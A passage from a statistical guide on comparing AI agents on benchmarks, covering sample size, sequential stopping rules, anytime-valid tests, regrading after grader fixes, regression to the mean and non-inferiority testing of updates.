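Running one agent twice also helps estimate $d$. Agent A solves 20 of its 50 tasks half the time, so two runs of A would disagree on about 10 tasks, or 20%. An agent's run noise is the average of $p(1-p)$ over tasks, and $d$ for two different agents is never below the sum of their run noise. If B is as inconsistent as A, planning for less than 20% is too optimistic. Assuming that the agents succeed independently gives a rough ceiling on $d$. With scores of 60% and 70%, the ceiling is 46%, or 350 tasks for a 10-point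 gap. Real agents usually solve more of the same tasks than independence would predict, so $d$ is usually below this ceiling.

Published results can replace a pilot when the models are similar. Kotawala's counts for neighbouring models on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard imply discordant shares from 0.4% to 26%. The lowest is for two closely related versions of one model, while models from different developers usually disagreed on 20% or more of questions. These models answered single questions, so the shares are probably too low for agents, which can go wrong at any of dozens of steps.

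The gap $g$ should be the smallest one that would change a decision, not an estimate from a pilot. A customer who would switch agents for a 5-point improvement should plan to detect 5 points, even if a pilot measures a different gap. With 20 tasks, the measured gap has a standard error of around 11 points, so it can easily be twice the true gap, and a test planned around it would have only a quarter of the tasks it needs.

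### Power computed after the fact

Some evaluators calculate power after the experiment, using the gap they observed. For A and B, the gap is 1.41 standard errors, and the normal approximation gives an "observed power" of 29%. This low figure doesn't show that the test was too weak to find a difference.

Observed power adds no information beyond the p-value, because both depend only on how many standard errors the observed gap is from zero. On any benchmark, a gap of 1.96 standard errors has a p-value of 0.05 and an observed power of 50%. Every non-significant result therefore has an observed power below 50%, even when the agents are equal.

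Kotawala proposes a related ratio, the number of tasks in the benchmark divided by the number needed to detect the observed gap with 80% power. He calls a gap "resolved" if the ratio is at least 1, and acknowledges that for a single pair of models the ratio is only another form of the p-value. Gemma-7B's lead over Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, which was barely significant in the chi-square test, has a ratio of about one half, so detecting a gap that small with 80% power would take about twice as many questions as HellaSwag has.

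The ratio is more useful for showing how well a whole leaderboard can distinguish between models. Kotawala computed it for 40 pairs of models on four benchmarks with 1,172 to 10,042 questions. The benchmarks resolved none of the seven gaps of 2 points or less, six of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points, and all 23 larger gaps. For A and B, the confidence interval of −4.4 to +23.7 points better shows how uncertain the gap remains after 50 tasks.

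### A calculator mistake that halves the answer

Many power calculators are designed for two separate groups, such as patients on a drug and patients on a placebo. To use one for agents that share tasks, people sometimes multiply the number of tasks it gives by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' results. Kotawala shows how this can go wrong in an example with pass rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30.

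The variance of the difference between two agents with similar pass rates $p$ is about $2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$, with the factor of 2 because both agents' results vary. A common textbook formula for the number of tasks divides 7.85 by the square of Cohen's $h$, a measure of the distance between two proportions. Here that gives 736 tasks, which is enough to compare one agent with a fixed, known rate, because the formula includes only one agent's variance. Multiplying 736 by $1-\rho = 0.70$ gives 515 tasks, about half the correct number of 1,028.

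A test with 515 tasks would have 51% power instead of 80%. Kotawala proves that the shortcut always gives about half the correct number of tasks when the gap is small.

He reports getting 736 from the program G*Power and from the `pwr` package for R. But the two-group function in `pwr` is meant to return the number for each group, which is 1,471. Multiplying that by 0.70 gives 1,030, which is nearly correct, so the mistake may be less common than his comparison suggests. The formula based on $d$ avoids this mistake because the discordant tasks already reflect both agents' variation. In this example $d$ is 0.33, and the formula gives 1,028 directly.

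### What looking early does to the error rate

Each look at the results before a test ends is another chance for equally good agents to appear different. An evaluator who has paid for 620 tasks will probably still look early, because finishing them all seems wasteful if B is far ahead after 200.

Suppose the agents are equal and the evaluator tests them five times, after each fifth of the tasks, stopping if the p-value is below 0.05. If the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1-0.95^5$, or 23%. They aren't independent, because each one includes all the earlier tasks. With $Z^*_i$ as the test statistic from batch $i$ alone, the statistic at look $k$ is

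$$Z_k = \frac{Z^*_1+\dots+Z^*_k}{\sqrt{k}}$$

so the correlation between looks $j$ and $k$ is $\sqrt{j/k}$ when $j$ is the earlier one. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe how to calculate the chance of crossing a threshold at each look without having crossed it before. With a threshold of 1.96 every time, the total is 5% after one look, 8.3% after two, 10.7% after three, 12.6% after four and 14.2% after five. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated nearly 20% for ten looks.

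The same thing happens when an evaluator runs 50 tasks, gets a p-value of 0.08, and adds 50 more in the hope of a clearer result. If they would have stopped after the first 50 with a p-value below 0.05, this counts as two looks, and the false-alarm rate is 8.3%.

Confidence intervals have the same problem. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 evaluations of an agent and recalculated a 95% interval for its success rate after every attempt, up to 3,000. Only 53.5% of the evaluations had intervals that all contained the true rate.

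### Dropping weak agents after a few tasks

Cancer researchers had a similar problem with new drugs, most of which don't work. Simon's *Optimal Two-Stage Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials* (1989) provides tables for trials that stop testing a drug if it does poorly in a small first group of patients. Each design compares one success rate with a fixed threshold, so it suits a team deciding whether a single agent is good enough to use.

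Suppose a team has no use for an agent that solves 60% of its tasks and would be happy with one that solves 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of approving a 60% agent and a 20% chance of rejecting an 80% agent. Simon's optimal design for these values works like this:

1. Run the agent on 11 tasks. If it solves 7 or fewer, reject it.
2. Otherwise, run it on 32 more.
3. If it has solved 30 or fewer of all 43, reject it. With 31 or more, approve it.

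The binomial distribution gives the average cost. An agent with a true rate of 60% solves 7 or fewer of the first 11 tasks with a probability of 0.704. The expected number of tasks is therefore

$$11 + (1-0.704)\times 32 = 20.5$$

which matches Simon's table. Among all two-stage designs with these error limits, this one has the lowest expected number for a 60% agent.

Simon also tabulates a "minimax" design, which has the smallest possible maximum number of tasks. The comparison below adds a one-stage test with the same error limits, as well as results for an agent with an 80% success rate, calculated from the same distribution.

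| | Optimal | Minimax | One stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject after the first stage with | 7 or fewer of 11 | 8 or fewer of 13 | – |
| Reject at the end with | 30 or fewer of 43 | 25 or fewer of 35 | 26 or fewer of 36 |
| Average tasks, 60% agent | 20.5 | 20.8 | 36 |
| Average tasks, 80% agent | 37.8 | 32.8 | 36 |
| 80% agent rejected after the first stage | 16% | 10% | – |

*Modified Simon's minimax and optimal two-stage designs* warns that the optimal design can stop good treatments too often at the first stage, especially when the allowed chance of missing one is 20%. This test allows that same 20%, and under the optimal design 16 of the 20 percentage points come from the first 11 tasks. The minimax design needs only 0.3 more tasks on average for a weak agent and is better in every other respect, so it seems the better choice for this test. For other bars, the R function described in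 R Documentation's *ph2simon* computes both designs.

Some of Simon's choices reflect the conditions of clinical trials. He used two stages because doctors may have to wait weeks or months to see whether a tumour shrinks, and pausing enrolment more than once would disrupt a trial. He didn't allow early approval because researchers usually want more data on a promising drug. An agent's result is often available within hours, and a pause harms nobody. A team running tasks one at a time can stop as soon as the outcome is certain. In the optimal design, a fourth failure within the first 11 tasks or a thirteenth overall guarantees rejection, and a thirty-first success guarantees approval. Stopping at that point saves a few runs without changing either error rate.

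An approved agent got past the first stage partly by luck, so its score tends to be slightly too high, and the ordinary exact interval no longer has its stated coverage. Simon refers to special intervals that account for the early stopping rule. Approval also means only that the agent's true success rate is probably above 60%, since 31 successes out of 43 (72%) are enough to pass.

The design can compare two agents if it counts only discordant tasks. If the agents are equal, B wins half of these. To distinguish that from B winning 70%, Simon's table gives two thresholds: B has to win at least 9 of the first 15 discordant tasks for the test to continue, and at least 27 of all 43. If a fifth of tasks are discordant, the first stage takes about 75 tasks and the full test about 215, and the test can detect a gap of 8 points. A and B have only 13 discordant tasks after 50, so they would still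 be in the first stage.

### Planned looks at two agents

Group-sequential designs allow a test to stop early in favour of either agent. The evaluator decides in advance how many times to look at the results, and uses stricter thresholds than a single test would need, so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. DeMets and Lan describe the two best-known sets of thresholds. Stuart Pocock's set uses the same threshold at every look, which is 2.41 for five looks. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's set starts very high and falls with each look. For five looks, the threshold at look $k$ is $2.04\sqrt{5/k}$.

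For a comparison on 250 tasks with a look after every 50, the thresholds are:

| Tasks so far | Pocock | p-value needed | O'Brien–Fleming | p-value needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 100 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 150 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.63 | 0.0085 |
| 200 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 250 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

At each look, the evaluator calculates $z$ from the chi-square version of McNemar's test and stops if $z$ exceeds the threshold in either direction. For A and B, $z$ is 1.39 after 50 tasks, so the comparison continues under both rules. Stopping at this look was very unlikely under O'Brien–Fleming, because even if B won every discordant task, it would need 21 of them to reach the threshold of 4.56.

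Pocock's rule stops a test sooner when the gap is large, but its final threshold is much stricter than 1.96, so the maximum number of tasks has to rise by about 23% to keep 80% power. The O'Brien–Fleming rule raises the maximum by only about 3%. It suits an evaluator who expects to run most of the tasks and wants to stop early only for a very large lead.

A trial that began in 1978 used the O'Brien–Fleming rule, with seven planned looks, to compare the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 heart-attack patients. At the fifth look, the test statistic was close to the threshold but did not cross it. At the sixth, it was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23. The monitoring board discussed at length whether to stop, partly because stopping would leave the drug's effect after five years unknown, and then ended the trial almost a year early.

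That board met according to the calendar, while the thresholds assumed equal amounts of new data between looks. Lan and DeMets therefore developed the alpha-spending function, which specifies how much of the 5% the test may use by the time a given share of the data is in. One version that resembles Pocock's rule has spent

$$0.05\,\ln\!\big(1+(e-1)\,t\big)$$

when a fraction $t$ of the planned tasks is complete. At the halfway point that is 3.1%, while a version resembling O'Brien–Fleming has spent 0.6%. The evaluator can then look after 60 tasks or after 110 without having planned it, as long as the function and the total number of tasks stay the same. Someone who tried hard to exploit this, by timing looks to suit the results, could at worst double the error rate, and with the usual functions the effect is small.

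All these thresholds depend on a normal approximation that is poor for ten discordant tasks. A cruder but safer option for a small benchmark is to run the exact test at each of five looks, declaring a difference only if the p-value is below 0.01. This keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

### Tests that can stop at any time

Some methods keep their error rate below 5% even when the evaluator doesn't know in advance how many times they will check the results or whether they will add tasks later. These methods are easiest to understand as a bet.

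A gambler starts with one dollar and bets part of the balance on B in each discordant task, meaning one that only one of the agents solves. If B wins, the balance grows by the fraction staked, and if A wins, it shrinks by the same fraction. If the agents are equal, these bets are fair, and no strategy can make the balance grow on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of a fair game ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most one in 20. An evaluator can therefore check the balance after every task and declare a difference if it ever reaches 20 dollars.

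The best stake depends on how much better B is, which nobody knows. Kotawala spreads the starting dollar over 98 strategies, half of them betting on A. After B has won $b$ discordant tasks and A has won $c$, the total balance is the average of

$$\frac{\theta^{\,b}(1-\theta)^{c}}{(1/2)^{b+c}}$$

over values of $\theta$ from 0.01 to 0.99, leaving out 0.50. With 9 wins for B and 4 for A it is about 0.82, so the gambler has lost money and has no evidence of a difference. If one agent won every discordant task, it would take eight in a row to reach 20, compared with six in the ordinary exact test.

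In Kotawala's reanalysis of the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, the freedom to stop early multiplied the number of questions required by 2.15. The threshold for the test statistic rises from 1.96 to about 3.3, so the approximate doubling he attributes to the threshold applies to the number of questions instead. One more pair of neighbouring models became unresolved, because it would have needed about 12,400 questions and the benchmark has 12,032. In simulations of two pairs with real differences, the test stopped on average after 1.84 to 2.32 times as many questions as a fixed design used.

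For a planned comparison of two agents, doubling the number of tasks adds a lot of work, and a group-sequential design is usually the better choice. The extra work is easier to justify for a public leaderboard, where results arrive continuously and anyone can look at them.

Confidence sequences apply the same idea to intervals. In the simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the ordinary intervals all contained the true rate in 53.5% of evaluations, compared with 99.5% for a confidence sequence. By the last attempt, the confidence sequence was wider on average than the ordinary interval.

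### Rank confidence sequences

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, extended the betting method to whole rankings in September 2026. For each model, their method gives a set of possible ranks. With a probability of at least 95%, every set contains the model's true rank at every look. The procedure after each task is:

1. For every ordered pair of models, update the balance of a gambler who bets that one will outscore the other.
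2. For each possible ordering of the models, including ties, average the balances of all the gamblers who should not be able to profit if that ordering is correct. Discard the ordering permanently once the average reaches 20.
3. Report only the ranks and comparisons on which all the remaining orderings agree.
4. Stop running any model whose question has an answer, for instance whether it is in the top three.

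Eight models already have 545,835 possible orderings, so for larger groups Khosravi and Huo use a quicker rule that may confirm slightly fewer comparisons.

They first simulated six equally good models on 2,000 questions, looking at the results 200 times. Ordinary rank intervals, already corrected for the number of comparisons, were wrong at least once in 30% of runs with exact McNemar tests and 51% with a normal approximation. Their own method was wrong at least once in 1.6% of runs. With a single planned look, the ordinary intervals were wrong in less than 4% of runs, so the repeated looks caused the errors.

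The method needs fewer evaluations because it drops models one at a time. In a simulation with 20 models and 5,000 questions, it identified the top three using 22% of a full evaluation, compared with 84% when all 20 models had to stop at the same time. Khosravi and Huo also replayed real results from 395 language models on six question-answering benchmarks. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, the method determined whether each model was in the top three using 6.2% of a full evaluation.

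That figure is low mainly because most of the 395 models scored far below the top three. Among only the 20 highest-scoring models, identifying the top three took 31% of a full evaluation on MMLU and 68% on HellaSwag. On ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, where the top 20 were almost indistinguishable, stopping early saved almost nothing. The "true" ranking in these experiments was based on the recorded answers to the full benchmark, and a new run or different questions might rank the models differently.

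The smallest of these benchmarks has 817 questions, and the savings would largely disappear on a benchmark with 50 tasks. With the default bets and only two agents, confirming that one is better at tasks in general takes at least 13 discordant tasks, even if the same agent wins them all. A and B had 13 discordant tasks and B won nine, so the test could not confirm that B is better.

Shi and colleagues instead save money by stopping individual runs early. They trained a program on other agents' past runs to predict whether the current run will succeed, and they stop the run once the predicted outcome is likely enough. On SWE-bench Verified, this cut the number of steps by 26% and changed an agent's pass rate by 1.1 points on average. The method works on a benchmark of any size that has enough past runs to learn from, but a 1.1-point error is a serious problem when trying to detect a 2-point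 gap.

### Tasks in random order

Every method that stops early assumes that the tasks completed so far are a fair sample of the rest. Many benchmarks list their tasks by project, subject or difficulty. An evaluator who ran SWE-bench Verified in alphabetical order of project would have results from only one or two projects at an early check. Simon raises the same concern about trials with very small first stages, because the first patients to enter may not be typical.

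Khosravi and Huo therefore require a random task order, drawn from a recorded seed before the evaluation and shared by all the models. An evaluator can drop a model early but can't use the results so far to choose the next task. Khosravi and Huo's calculation also accounts for the shrinking number of tasks that remain. The guarantee from Ameur and colleagues doesn't apply to working through a small benchmark without repeats, because it requires a new, independent draw for every task and an agent that doesn't change during the test.

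Running many tasks in parallel can undo the random order. Short tasks finish first, so the first 50 results may come from the 50 quickest tasks, which agents often solve more easily. At each look, the evaluator should count only the tasks that come before the first unfinished one in the random list.

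## Does a score drop after a fix mean anything?

Suppose agent B sometimes deletes files by mistake, so its developers update its scaffold. B solved 35 of the 50 tasks before the update and 29 after. The update may have caused the 12-percentage-point drop, or B may just have been less lucky the second time.

B's score could also fall from 35 to 29 with no change to B, because the benchmark's maintainers fixed the grader or the tasks. The amount of the drop that could be due to chance depends on what they changed and whether B attempted the tasks again.

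| What changed | What to compare | Where chance comes in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent or its model | Both versions of the agent on the same tasks | The runs and the choice of tasks |
| The grader | Old and new grades of the same saved runs | Only in claims about other runs or tasks |
| The tasks or their environment | New runs on the old and new versions of the tasks | The runs, whose noise mixes with the effect of the repair |

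### A changed agent on the same tasks

An evaluator can treat the old and new versions of B as two agents and apply McNemar's test to the tasks that only one of them solves. Say the new version fails eight tasks that the old one solved and solves two that the old one failed. The exact two-sided p-value is

$$2\times\frac{1+10+45}{1024}=0.11$$

Newcombe's interval for the change runs from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 0.6, so the update may have seriously hurt performance or not hurt it at all.

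An evaluator who only wants to detect losses can use a one-sided test, which halves the p-value to 0.055, but only if they chose the direction before seeing the results. *TestPrism* (2026) describes such a test for deciding whether a language model should follow a new strategy. The developers compared one finished candidate with the existing strategy on 100 tasks held out of the search. They would adopt the candidate only if it did better, with a one-sided exact p-value of at most 0.05, and the p-value was 0.006. Under their rules, if the candidate had failed, they could not have used those 100 tasks to look for another.

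*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) developed the one-sided exact test into a standard check for changes that make a model cheaper to run. Many of these changes store the model's numbers with fewer bits, which may harm its answers. The table shows some of the paper's results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks.

| Change | Questions with a different result | Change in accuracy | p-value |
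|---|---|---|---|
| None, same model run again | 1.3% | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
| Different hardware | 2.7% | +0.14 points | 0.92 |
| 8-bit version of the model | 8.7% | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and cache | 9.0% | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 points | below 0.00001 |

The 8-bit model and the 8-bit cache changed almost the same number of results. The 8-bit model lost 1,095 questions and gained 1,106, so the changes nearly balanced out. With the 8-bit cache, the model lost 1,241 and gained 1,042. The number of changed results therefore doesn't show whether a model got worse. Some results also changed when nothing about the model had changed.

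Kübler and colleagues illustrate the test's sensitivity with a 0.29-point drop it flagged for the larger Llama 3.3 70B on 20,282 questions. The p-value was 0.025, but they ran three versions of the test on each model and flagged a drop if any version gave a p-value below 0.05. A strict correction for three tests would raise the p-value to 0.075, so the evidence for this drop is rather weak. The much clearer 0.79-point drop would still take about 9,000 questions to detect four times out of five, and on a 50-task benchmark it would amount to less than half a task.

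They also suggest leaving out questions whose results rarely change. After running the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro, they could remove almost half of the questions and still keep 86% to 89% of those whose results changed in two of the compressed versions of the model. Doing the same with agents would save money, but a test without the easiest tasks could miss a fault that makes the agent fail them. Basedash, a company whose chat agent answers questions about business data, keeps five tasks that every model always solved and treats any failure on them as an alarm.

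### Grading saved runs again

Now suppose that B is unchanged, and the maintainers discover that their grader accepted incomplete solutions. They fix it and regrade B's 50 saved runs. Six of the 35 passes become failures, which again lowers the score from 70% to 58%.

This time the drop isn't due to chance, because the runs are the same and only the grading differs. B's score on those runs was 12 points too high by the repaired grader's standard. A p-value would only confuse matters, because six revoked passes would be significant under McNemar's test and five would not, even though the score fell in both cases.

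The drop becomes uncertain when used to predict how often the repaired grader would reject B's passes on other tasks. The repaired grader rejected 6 of B's 35 passes (17%), with an exact 95% interval of 7% to 34%. If B still passed 70% of tasks under the old grader, the repair would lower its score by 5 to 24 percentage points. The interval assumes B's passes are a random sample, which is doubtful if the tasks were hand-picked or related.

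Re-grading is also less exact when the grader is a language model. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) reports that the same grader, run twice on the same work, agreed with itself at 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A grader from another model family ranked the agents in the same order but scored them about 11.5 points higher. An evaluator should therefore grade the saved runs several times with both the old and new versions of the grader, to separate the effect of the fix from the grader's inconsistency.

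Part of that inconsistency is avoidable. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), agreement between two models was 0.63 on a similar scale when they judged directly whether an agent had succeeded. It rose to 0.81 when the models recorded only individual facts and a fixed rule produced the verdict.

### Grading errors on two leaderboards

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) re-graded saved runs from HAL and from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Liu didn't run any agents, so noise from new runs can't explain the resulting changes.

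HAL's airline benchmark tested nine models with two scaffolds, the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling and HAL's own general-purpose Generalist. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the models solved 30% with Generalist, 13 percentage points fewer than with Tool-Calling. The lower score seems to result from using a general-purpose scaffold.

But the grader ran only if the conversation formally ended, for instance when the simulated customer replied with a stop signal. Generalist often sent a closing message and exited without waiting for a reply. HAL then recorded a failure without checking the agent's work. The grader checked 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of Generalist's. When Liu graded the rest, Generalist's score rose to 43% and the two scaffolds tied.

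Most of the increase came from tasks that only require looking something up, which the benchmark passes whenever the agent leaves the database unchanged, even if it does nothing useful. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist's score rose from 28% to 33%, and all 23 newly passed conversations contained the required change. So the correction shows that HAL had graded the scaffolds unequally, but it is much weaker evidence that Generalist serves customers as well as Tool-Calling does.

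The re-grading was also inexact. When Liu replayed conversations that HAL had already graded, the results matched HAL's for 97% of Tool-Calling conversations and 84% of Generalist ones. Almost all the Generalist mismatches were passes in HAL's records but failures in the replay, so if 43% is wrong, it is probably too low. The order of the two scaffolds changed for only one of the nine models, and each model's comparison is based on 40 to 82 Generalist runs.

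HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning in October 2026, but left the old scores in place. HAL has a page for a shorter version of the benchmark, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps 26 of the 50 tasks and drops those with faulty grading or descriptions. Anyone with the saved runs can exactly recalculate an old score on those 26 tasks. The difference between a new 26-task score and an old 50-task score would reflect the change in tasks as well as any change in the agent.

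On τ²-bench, Liu examined three re-grades:

| Part of the benchmark | What changed | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | The maintainers announced a repair to the grader | 4 of 136 pairs of agents switched order |
| Airline | New grading criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | 77 of 800 results changed, and scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points |
| Telecom | The re-grading software misread four files | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

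The banking repair was correct, and it still moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The model rose because the old grader had rejected more of its valid work than of other models' work, not because it had improved relative to them.

The telecom drops came from a mistake in the re-grading. The software decided which tools to rebuild by checking for a single agent name, but four files used a closely related name. It replayed those runs without the simulated customer's tools, printed warnings, and still produced a score. Liu isolated the cause by finding that a similar file with the expected name kept its original score. Evaluators can run the same check by also re-grading some saved runs that the fix shouldn't affect. If those grades change, something is wrong with the re-grading.

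Basedash's comparison tool gives no verdict if the two scores come from different versions of the benchmark, data or grader. That rule would have stopped a reader from treating an old τ²-bench score and a re-graded one as comparable.

### Repaired tasks and new runs

Some repairs make saved runs useless. If maintainers rewrite a task's instructions or give the agent more memory, the agent has to attempt the task again. The new score then reflects both the repair and the luck of the new runs.

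That luck can easily look like an effect of the fix. Agent A solves each of 20 of its 50 tasks only half the time. If it attempts all 50 again with nothing changed, its score drops by at least 6 points about 21% of the time and by at least 12 points about 4% of the time.

To measure the effect of a fix, an evaluator needs new runs of both the old and fixed versions of the tasks, made at the same time and with the same model, scaffold and time limits. The effect is the average task-by-task difference in score between the two versions. An old published score is a worse baseline, because the model or the servers may have changed since then. Running each version several times helps a great deal, since the claim is usually about these particular tasks.

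Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, ran 19 agents on both Terminal-Bench 2.0 and version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. The two rankings were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.96, though some agents moved by up to three places. Individual scores changed by as much as 12 points. Based on the pass rates listed for each repaired task, the repairs raised the average score by about 4 points.

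Five tasks account for 63% of the total change in those pass rates. On one of them, which involves code that works in both C and Python, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the maintainers repaired the tests. That increase is so large that no significance test is needed to conclude that the repair mattered.

Smaller changes are harder to interpret. Most of the published rates are multiples of one sixtieth, so each task was probably run about 60 times on each version. With that many runs, the change in a task's pass rate can have a standard error of up to 9 points from run noise alone, and 18 of the 28 tasks changed by less than that. On four tasks, the maintainers repaired only the reference solution, which agents don't see. The pass rate stayed the same on one of these tasks and fell by 5, 5 and 7 points on the others, probably because of run noise.

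These four tasks aren't a perfect control, because a reference solution can also affect grading. In a fifth task of this kind, a faulty build had left the tests without a correct answer to compare against, so they accepted wrong outputs. After the repair, the pass rate fell from 53% to 37%. Knowing how the fault worked makes this drop more convincing than its size alone would.

For another five tasks, the maintainers changed only the tests. Evaluators who had saved the final state of each container could have re-graded their old runs on those tasks instead of running the agents again. Re-grading costs less and adds no run-to-run noise.

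Time limits also need to match before and after the fix. Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of failed runs timed out. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2, but most of that gap disappeared when agents had up to 32 times as long. An agent's score could therefore drop after a fix that had nothing to do with speed, because the server was slower.

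### Running only the tasks that passed before

Developers often check an update by rerunning the tasks that the agent used to solve. This saves money, but it almost guarantees a drop.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of solving each of 25 tasks and a 30% chance of solving each of another 25. On average it solves 22.5 of the easier tasks and 7.5 of the harder ones, for a total of 30. If the developers rerun only tasks that passed, the expected pass rate is

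$$\frac{22.5\times 0.9+7.5\times 0.3}{30}=75\%$$

The agent appears to have lost a quarter of the tasks it could solve, even though it hasn't changed. The 30 passes included some lucky ones on harder tasks, and the agent is unlikely to repeat all of them on the next run. In general, the expected pass rate when rerunning the passed tasks is the average of $p^2$ divided by the average of $p$, where $p$ is the agent's chance of solving each task in the full set. This rate is below 100% unless the agent solves each task either always or never.

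The opposite mistake makes a useless fix look effective. The same agent fails 20 tasks on average, and if its developers rerun only those, it solves 37.5% of them, or seven or eight tasks, the second time. A developer who had just edited the prompt would probably credit the edit.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. *The need to control for regression to the mean* explains that people tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, so many would improve even with a useless drug. A placebo group improves for the same reason, so researchers can compare the treated group with it. The equivalent for agents is to run the old version again on the same selected tasks. If both versions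 solve about 75% of the tasks that passed earlier, there is no sign that the update did harm.

Choosing among several updates creates a similar problem. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for answering questions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements when tested on 600 separate questions.

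When 16 questions were used to choose rewrites, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the separate ones. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. With 16 questions, the validation scores of two established prompt-optimising programs, GEPA and MIPROv2, overstated their gains by 26 and 7 points respectively.

These models answered single questions, but agent developers also select for luck when they keep whichever change scores best on a small benchmark, so they should expect a lower score on new tasks even if nothing has broken. Hu and Tang found that testing the original and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, though a single estimate of the gain was still typically off by about 6 points.

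### Showing that a change did no harm

Suppose another update to B loses three tasks and gains two. The score falls by 2 points, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1. The change has a standard error of 4.5 points, so even a loss of about 9 points is compatible with the results, though the developers might report "no significant drop".

Clinical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment works about as well as the standard one. They use a non-inferiority test, for which they choose a margin in advance, the largest loss they would accept. The test starts from the assumption that the new treatment is worse by at least that margin, and they conclude that the treatment is good enough only if the data rule this out.

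For an agent, let $\hat g$ be the observed change in its score (negative for a drop) and $m$ the margin. At the usual 5% error rate, the update passes if

$$\frac{\hat g+m}{\text{standard error}}>1.645$$

This is the same as requiring the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval to be above $-m$. If the update truly changes nothing and a share $d$ of tasks is discordant, the number of tasks needed to pass four times out of five is

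$$N=\frac{(1.645+0.84)^2\,d}{m^2}$$

Ruling out a 5-point loss with a 5% error rate and 80% power takes about 250 tasks if 10% of them have different results before and after the fix. *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, the protocol for a dental trial, uses the same margin, error rate and power.

| Share of discordant tasks | 10-point margin | 5-point margin | 2-point margin |
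|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 tasks | 250 tasks | 1,550 tasks |
| 20% | 120 tasks | 490 tasks | 3,100 tasks |
| 30% | 190 tasks | 740 tasks | 4,600 tasks |

These numbers are for updates that do no harm. An update that lowers the true score by 2 points is within a 5-point margin, but with 250 tasks it would pass only about 44% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 680 tasks.

The simple formula is unreliable when only a few tasks are discordant. According to *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, the standard choice for paired yes-or-no results is a score test by Nam, with matching confidence intervals by Tango. A score test calculates the standard error assuming the true loss equals the margin, so it still works when the observed results barely differ. The paper proposes its own method for data with missing results. In the study that prompted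 the paper, each stroke patient had one ward round by video and one in person on the same day, much as two versions of an agent attempt the same tasks.

Fifty tasks can't provide much reassurance, whatever formula is used. Even if the new version gives the same result on every task, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit for the share of tasks it loses is 5.8%. Ruling out a 5% loss at that confidence level takes at least 59 tasks with no losses.

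*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) examines the rule of releasing every update that shows no significant harm. In its example, an update lowers the true score by 20 points, the developers would tolerate a drop of 5, and the measured change has a standard error of 10 points. The rule releases this update 56% of the time, while a non-inferiority test releases it less than 0.1% of the time. Under the first rule, noisier evaluations make harmful updates easier to release, so developers could pass more updates by testing on fewer tasks.

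They also simulated models that have to stay within a tolerance in each of 32 categories. A rule based on testing for significant harm, corrected for the number of categories, released a harmful model 99.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the non-inferiority test. But the harmful model exceeded the 2-point tolerance by only 0.2 points in one category, so the contrast is less alarming than it sounds, and the 20-point example is a better argument for the non-inferiority test.

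The non-inferiority test also often blocks harmless updates. In an experiment with real data on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues had too little data to approve any update, so they kept the old model every time, even when an update improved average accuracy. A team with 50 tasks and frequent updates would probably find this unacceptable. It could widen the margin, run each task several times, or release the update while acknowledging that a moderate loss is possible. Repeated runs reduce only the random variation between runs of the same task, so they help most when the update affects all tasks about equally.

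*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* suggests asking, before relying on any check of this kind, how often it raises an alarm when nothing has changed and how large a drop it can catch. Running the old version against itself answers the first question, and a power calculation answers the second. Basedash's power calculation showed that its benchmark could reliably detect only drops of about 10 points or more. The company was considering a cheaper model that scored about 7 points lower. A later task-by-task comparison put the loss at 7.3 points, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 14.6, and the company kept its existing model.

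### Did the fix hurt one agent more than another?

Suppose the developers of A and B adopt the same scaffold update. A loses nine tasks and gains one, a 16-point drop with a p-value of 0.02. B loses eight and gains two, a 12-point drop with a p-value of 0.11. These results are weak evidence that the update hurt A but not B.

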